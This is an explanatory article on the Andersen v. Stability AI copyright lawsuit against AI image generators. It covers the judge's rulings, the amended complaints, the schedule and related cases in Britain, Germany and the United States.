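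He also found no facts showing how typing an artist's name could produce a picture that people familiar with her style would mistake for hers, and so damage her reputation. In any case, the plaintiffs had told him that their claims against DeviantArt and Midjourney were about the companies' decision to design products that respond to artists' names, not about users typing those names into prompts. The images that people had reportedly made with McKernan's name therefore had little bearing on these claims.

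The companies also argued preemption, the rule that the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights. Orrick thought this was a strong argument against any claim to own a style, but possibly not against a claim about names, so he postponed the question. He also postponed ruling on DeviantArt's free-speech defense. California courts protect a work that uses a person's likeness if it adds enough new creative material, and before applying that test, Orrick wanted evidence about the pictures people get when they use artists' names in prompts.

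DeviantArt also asked the judge to strike the publicity claims under California's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant mainly to discourage others from speaking. Under this law, a defendant must first show that a claim arises from its exercise of free speech. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claim. A defendant who wins the motion can usually recover its legal fees from the plaintiff.

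According to The Fashion Law, DeviantArt argued in a motion to strike that DreamUp helps people create new visual works, which the First Amendment protects, and that those works contribute to public discussion of popular artistic styles. Stability and Midjourney joined the motion. Orrick postponed ruling on it because he had just dismissed the claims it targeted. After the plaintiffs dropped those claims, DeviantArt renewed the motion and asked for its fees. Orrick denied the motion under an exemption for suits in the public interest (*Order Denying Motion to Strike and Requests for Fees*, 2024).

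### Unfair competition, contract and declaratory relief

Orrick ruled that the Copyright Act preempted the unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on copyright infringement. He let the plaintiffs try again on the other grounds. He dismissed the part based on CMI along with the CMI claim itself. In their briefs, the plaintiffs had also argued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, that users might think the artists had made, sponsored or approved the outputs. Orrick noted that this theory was not in the *Complaint* and that the plaintiffs had pleaded no facts to support it.

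The contract claim against DeviantArt rested on terms that McKernan and unnamed others had accepted. DeviantArt answered that the terms the plaintiffs had cited restricted its users' conduct, not its own. The plaintiffs then turned to section 16, which they had not cited in the *Complaint* and which gives DeviantArt a limited license to use members' art to show it on its service. Orrick found that section 16 did not clearly cover their real grievance, which was that DeviantArt offered a product that someone else may have built partly from members' art. He also found that they had not shown that Stability had agreed to the terms, or that McKernan could enforce a contract between DeviantArt and Stability. He listed the four alleged misuses of personal data but did not analyze them separately.

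The companies argued that the request for declaratory relief merely repeated the other claims. Orrick refused to dismiss it on that ground while the plaintiffs' theories were still changing, but told them to say what they wanted him to declare. This is inconsistent with his conclusion, where he wrote that he had granted the motions "in full" except for Andersen's direct infringement claim against Stability. The passage on declaratory relief is the better guide because it is more specific and includes his reasons.

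Orrick also denied Midjourney's request to strike the class allegations. Midjourney had argued that ownership, registration, similarity and consent would differ too much from artist to artist for a class action. Orrick said he would consider the argument when the plaintiffs asked him to certify a class.

### The results and how lawyers read them

| Claim | Defendant | Result | Could the plaintiffs amend? | Main reason |
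|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and vicarious infringement (McKernan and Ortiz) | All | Dismissed with prejudice | No | No registered works |
| Direct infringement (Andersen) | Stability | Went forward, for her 16 registered collections | Not needed | Alleged copying for training was sufficient |
| Direct infringement (Andersen) | DeviantArt | Dismissed | Yes | No role in scraping or training; "compressed copies" unclear; no similar outputs |
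| Direct infringement (Andersen) | Midjourney | Dismissed | Yes | No facts about its own training; otherwise as for DeviantArt |
| Vicarious infringement (Andersen) | All | Dismissed | Yes | No adequately pleaded infringement by users |
| Removal of CMI | All | Dismissed | Yes | No specific CMI, and no clear account of who removed it or when |
| Publicity rights, statutory and common-law | All | Dismissed | Yes | No example of a plaintiff's name in advertising |
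| Unfair competition, based on copyright | All | Dismissed | Effectively no | Copyright Act preempts it |
| Unfair competition, other grounds | All | Dismissed | Yes | No facts showing deception; CMI claim had failed |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Dismissed | Yes | No term that DeviantArt had clearly broken |
| Declaratory relief | All | Dismissal denied, despite the wording of the conclusion | Yes | Too early to call it duplicative |

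Orrick gave the plaintiffs thirty days to file an amended complaint. Lawyers on each side emphasized the part of the order that favored them. *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* (Dunning and Harris, 2023) focused on the dismissals and suggested that building a product on someone else's trained model may not be enough for direct infringement. Dunning and Harris wrote for Cleary Gottlieb, Midjourney's law firm, and Dunning had filed Midjourney's reply brief while at another firm. They are right about the dismissals, but Orrick had asked for more facts about the downstream companies and had not ruled out their liability.

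Butterick, who represents the artists, told Schrader that Orrick had sustained their "core claim", which was "now on a path to trial", and that discovery was under way. The training claim was indeed central, but it had survived when no one had contested its legal basis. Stability could still seek summary judgment, which a court grants without trial when no material fact is in genuine dispute.

Other law firms emphasized the surviving claim more than Cleary Gottlieb did. Ball and colleagues put it in their headline, although they noted that the order was not binding precedent. Locke Lord's *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* (2023) described the order as a "roadmap" for pleading such claims and distinguished companies that train models from companies that use them.

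Orrick did not decide whether copying for training is fair use. Midjourney had reserved that defense in a footnote to its reply brief, where its lawyers wrote that the company "strongly disputes" that such training is anything other than fair use.

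## The amended complaint, the August 2024 ruling and the case since

The artists filed their amended complaint on 29 November 2023, the deadline Orrick had set. They sued a fourth company, Runway AI, added seven artists as plaintiffs, and expanded the complaint from 46 pages to 96. *Artist Sarah Anderson files first amended complaint in copyright suit* (2023), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, notes that the new complaint dropped the word "collage". Orrick had called the collage theory unclear and asked for more facts, so the post overstates his ruling when it says he rejected the theory. The plaintiffs kept the argument itself, still alleging in the *First Amended Complaint* that a diffusion model stores a sequence of steps for rebuilding each training image, and they reprinted the figure of two blended faces.

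### A separate case against each company

Orrick had told the plaintiffs to stop grouping the defendants together in their claims. The amended complaint contained seventeen counts, each against one company, and tied each company to particular versions of the software.

| Company | Software | What the plaintiffs alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL 1.0 | Trained both on LAION-5B and gave them away |
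| Runway | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Trained it on LAION-5B in 2022, gave it away and used it in its own product, AI Magic Tools |
| Midjourney | Its own models, plus a version of Stable Diffusion | Trained version 1 on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, and version 5 onward on LAION-5B |
| DeviantArt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Copied the model, which a Munich university group had trained, into DreamUp |

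Runway, a New York company, employed Patrick Esser, one of the main developers of the technology behind Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs could quote Runway's statement that it had used LAION-5B. For Midjourney, they relied on chat messages. Its founder, David Holz, had written in February 2022 that its data came from private partners and "some open ones like laion". The plaintiffs' evidence that Midjourney later switched to LAION-5B came from moderators of its Discord server, who may not have known. In their count over Midjourney's newer models, the plaintiffs mistakenly named Stability instead of Midjourney as the company that had used the artists' work.

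Registration still determined what each artist could claim. Andersen and five of the newcomers (Gerald Brom, Adam Ellis, Julia Kaye, Gregory Manchess and Jingna Zhang) had registered works before the original suit and brought the main copyright claims. Ortiz had registered some of her works only afterwards. She disclaimed any copyright claim against the three original defendants but brought one against Runway, presumably because it was new to the case.

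McKernan made no claim of copyright infringement but returned with claims over copyright management information (CMI), unjust enrichment and DeviantArt's terms of service. Two of the seven new plaintiffs, Hawke Southworth and the Polish fantasy painter Grzegorz Rutkowski, also brought those claims. Rutkowski joined Andersen, Brom, Kaye and Ortiz in bringing trademark claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, which replaced the publicity claims that Orrick had dismissed.

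### Chefs, teachers and uploaded pictures

In 2023, Orrick suggested that the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if users could make new works by typing Andersen's name. The plaintiffs tested this by typing "chef" and "teacher" into the Stability, Runway and Midjourney products, first alone and then with an artist's name. The results make up three of the fourteen exhibits listed on *Case updates*, a page on their lawyers' website, Stable Diffusion Litigation.

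Stability's product generated gothic chefs when given Brom's name, including one serving a shrunken skull. All three products generated Asian chefs in a photographic style when given Zhang's name. Many of Zhang's subjects are Asian, which the plaintiffs called incidental to her work. The plaintiffs could not test Andersen's, McKernan's or Ortiz's names on Stability's website. They alleged that the company had blocked those names after the suit began. But the other two products, when given Andersen's name, generated what the plaintiffs called "obvious variations" on the main character of *Sarah's Scribbles*.

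Most of these results show imitation of a style, which copyright does not protect. Andersen's results are stronger evidence because copyright can protect a distinctive character.

The plaintiffs also tested image prompts in Stability's Reimagine XL, where a CLIP model turns an uploaded picture into a list of numbers that steers the image generator. Stability had advertised that the generator did not use "a single pixel" of the original. The plaintiffs uploaded training images by eight of the artists and received pictures that they called substantially similar, "in some cases startlingly so". They inferred that the model must have stored protected parts of the originals.

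This inference is weak because the list of numbers describes the uploaded picture, so the program might produce a similar image even if that picture was not in its training data. The plaintiffs could have tested this by uploading pictures that were not used in training, but they described no such test.

The plaintiffs had better support in the research on memorization. They cited the extraction experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a May 2023 paper by Ryan Webster, who used a less strict test and found copies of training images in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney's version 4. They also cited Stephen Casper and colleagues, who asked Stable Diffusion for "artwork from" each of 70 artists. A CLIP model matched 81 percent of the images to the right artist, but this again measures style.

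The plaintiffs also quoted another of Mostaque's remarks about compressing the training images. He had said on a podcast that the model file "can recreate any of those and iterations of those". The claim is false for most of the images, but it was useful to the plaintiffs because it came from Stability's chief executive.

### The model as a copy

Stability moved to dismiss three of the four counts against it, but not the direct infringement count, according to Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024). Runway also did not challenge the training claim against it. So neither company asked Orrick to rule that training on copyrighted pictures is lawful, and Stability had not asked for that ruling in 2023 either.

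In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), issued on 12 August 2024, Orrick let all the copyright infringement claims go forward. He agreed with the companies that the plaintiffs should have asked permission before adding artists and claims, but said he would have given it.

Besides the claim over training, the plaintiffs had two theories of direct infringement. Under what Orrick called the "model theory", the finished model is an infringing copy of the training images, or a derivative work based on them. Under the "distribution theory", a company that gives people the model also gives them copies of the artists' works. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form.

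Runway argued that the plaintiffs had misread the research and had identified no outputs substantially similar to their works. Orrick held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough, pointing to Mostaque's remarks, the academic papers and the results of using the artists' names as prompts. The works might exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", but he did not consider that an obstacle at this stage. He cited a copyright treatise's point that a film is still a film on videotape or disc.

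The ruling reveals little about what the model contains. Runway asked Orrick to consider the full text of three academic articles that the plaintiffs had cited, but he refused to use them to resolve disputed facts. DeviantArt pointed out that the extraction experiments had produced few near-copies, but Orrick ruled that this did not defeat the claim, because the plaintiffs disputed what it meant. The companies can raise both points again at summary judgment.

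Orrick also left open whether the plaintiffs must show substantial similarity. He found ordinary copyright cases "unhelpful" because the plaintiffs alleged that the products use the works whenever they run. But he wrote that similarity might still be a hurdle for some theories, depending on how the products work and what they can produce. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court had rejected a claim that Meta's language models were themselves derivative works. Orrick considered the image generators, and the allegations about them, materially different.

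Orrick was most generous to the plaintiffs on their claim against DeviantArt, which had not trained a model. The plaintiffs offered no examples of DreamUp's output, but argued that developers had trained version 1.4 in much the same way as Runway's version 1.5, so version 1.4 probably retained protected material too. DeviantArt warned that this reasoning would make millions of people who had downloaded the software liable. Orrick allowed the claim and left DeviantArt's fair use defense for the evidence stage.

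Midjourney challenged the registrations, arguing that two of Brom's three covered only text and that Andersen and Kaye had not said which parts of their registered compilations were new. Orrick found that each artist bringing a copyright claim had at least one registration that looked valid. He also let the plaintiffs use unregistered works as evidence of how the products behave, but not as grounds for a copyright claim.

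### Induced infringement

The plaintiffs had replaced their vicarious infringement claim with one of induced infringement, alleging that Stability and Runway encouraged others to copy. If the model is an infringing copy, anyone who downloads it makes another. The plaintiffs also said Stability had promoted the model's ability to recreate training images.

Stability argued that a single remark by Mostaque could not prove that it intended to encourage infringement, especially since Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses. The Supreme Court had held in a 1984 case about video recorders that selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable. Orrick considered this lawsuit different because the plaintiffs alleged that Stable Diffusion necessarily uses copies or protected elements of their works when it runs. He found it plausible that Stability had built the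 model to facilitate infringement "by design". Stability called any reproduction of training images a glitch, but Orrick declined to decide that question without evidence.

Runway objected that the plaintiffs quoted only Stability's executives. Orrick thought it was enough at this stage for the plaintiffs to allege that Runway helped develop the model, knew how it used the training images, and distributed it.

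### The claims he dismissed

Orrick dismissed the CMI claims with prejudice. The plaintiffs had argued that Stability gave false information by asserting copyright in the model's license. Orrick found it implausible that anyone reading the license would think Stability was claiming rights in the artists' pictures.

The plaintiffs had also alleged that training strips out signatures, watermarks and captions. Orrick followed Judge Jon Tigar, who had ruled in the lawsuit over GitHub Copilot that a defendant "removes" copyright management information only if the resulting copy is otherwise identical. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of their works. Orrick acknowledged that the law was unsettled and that a Texas judge had rejected this requirement.

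The unjust enrichment claims failed because the plaintiffs based them on the use of their works, which the federal Copyright Act already covers. In their briefs, they said the claims were about their "artistic personas", but they had not said so in the complaint. Orrick gave them one last chance to rewrite these claims.

He dismissed the contract claim against DeviantArt with prejudice because nothing in its terms of service barred it from using Stable Diffusion, even if it knew that others had trained the model partly on its members' art. He also rejected a new claim that DeviantArt had violated its duty of good faith by competing with its members.

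These rulings left McKernan and Southworth with only the unjust enrichment claims, which they would have to replead.

### Midjourney's list of artists

The Lanham Act claims against Midjourney survived. In February 2022, Holz posted a link on Discord to a "style list" with more than 4,700 artists' names, including those of the five artists who brought these claims. Midjourney also ran an online gallery called "Showcase", which included pictures users had made using Andersen's and Brom's names.

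In their first claim, false endorsement, the five artists alleged that Midjourney had used their names in a way likely to make customers think the artists had approved its product. Midjourney replied that the list was not false, since its product did recognize the names, and that Holz had said they came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". Orrick left it to summary judgment to decide whether the list and the gallery would mislead a reasonable customer. He also postponed ruling on Midjourney's free-speech defense.

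Their other claim concerned trade dress, the distinctive look by which customers recognize who made a product. Kaye, for example, described hers as three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen. The plaintiffs said CLIP worked as a "trade-dress database" and that Midjourney was responsible when users imitated the artists' trade dress. Midjourney answered that the artists were trying to own artistic styles.

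Orrick agreed that nobody can claim "simple, cartoony drawings", but he let the claim proceed based on the combination of elements, the use of the artists' names and the alleged role of CLIP. He acknowledged a trademark treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style. The claim may be harder to prove than to plead, because CLIP learns associations between words and pictures without storing a separate record of each artist's look.

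### Discovery and the schedule

The artists filed a second amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to MLex's *Artists file second amended US copyright complaint against Stability AI* (2024). By February 2025 the two sides were arguing over how many witnesses the artists could question before trial, as Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* reported.

On 14 July 2025, a magistrate judge barred the artists' expert from seeing the companies' confidential information and source code. Law360 reported that the judge ruled the expert's work made him a "functional competitor" of the companies. This was a setback for the artists, because the main questions Orrick had postponed concern how the models work. The ruling did not decide whether a different expert could examine the material.

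PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) describes the latest schedule, which Orrick set on 28 September 2026 at the artists' request and over Stability's opposition:

- Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, two months later than before.
- Responsive reports are due on 25 January 2027 and replies on 11 March.
- Motions for class certification and summary judgment are due on 17 June 2027.
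- Orrick will hear both sets of motions on 29 September 2027.

There is no trial date. PayAuthors reports an extension of roughly three months, but by its own dates the hearing, previously set for 17 February 2027, was postponed by more than seven months. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant more continuances. On 6 October he refused a joint request for more time on written questions about the basis for each side's claims. By then the case was proceeding on copyright claims against all four companies and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney.

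### The same question in London and Munich

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model can be a copy of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under English law. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing article into the country. Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, like a downloaded model, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not a copy of them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

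A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that storing them in the models' weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

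The two European rulings do not bind Orrick, and they conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain, not that the model stored its photographs. In GEMA's case, the Munich judges had outputs showing that particular lyrics were in the model. The *Andersen* plaintiffs' argument is closer to GEMA's, but their published examples are less persuasive than reproduced lyrics because the examples show similar characters and styles or start from an uploaded picture.

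### Fair use and the Supreme Court

If the artists prove copying, the companies can still argue fair use. In 2025, American judges reached different results on that defense in cases about text. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense. Ross had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool that did not generate text. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion.

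Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win, particularly if a model floods the market with competing works. This reasoning could help the artists, who allege that image generators are already replacing paid commissions. McKernan found that the top search result for their name was a picture someone had made with Midjourney. But the artists would need evidence of lost sales or licensing income, and none of these rulings binds Orrick.

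The Supreme Court made the inducement claims harder to prove in March 2026. In *Cox v. Sony*, which concerned an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally, it held that a company is liable for contributing to customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing some of them will is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

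The artists can still use Mostaque's "recreate" remark against Stability. They can also argue that both companies tailored the model to infringement, though that is hard to show for software with so many lawful uses. Their claim against Runway looks weaker, because Orrick allowed it based largely on what Runway knew and its distribution of the model. The decision does not affect the claims that the companies themselves copied the artists' work.
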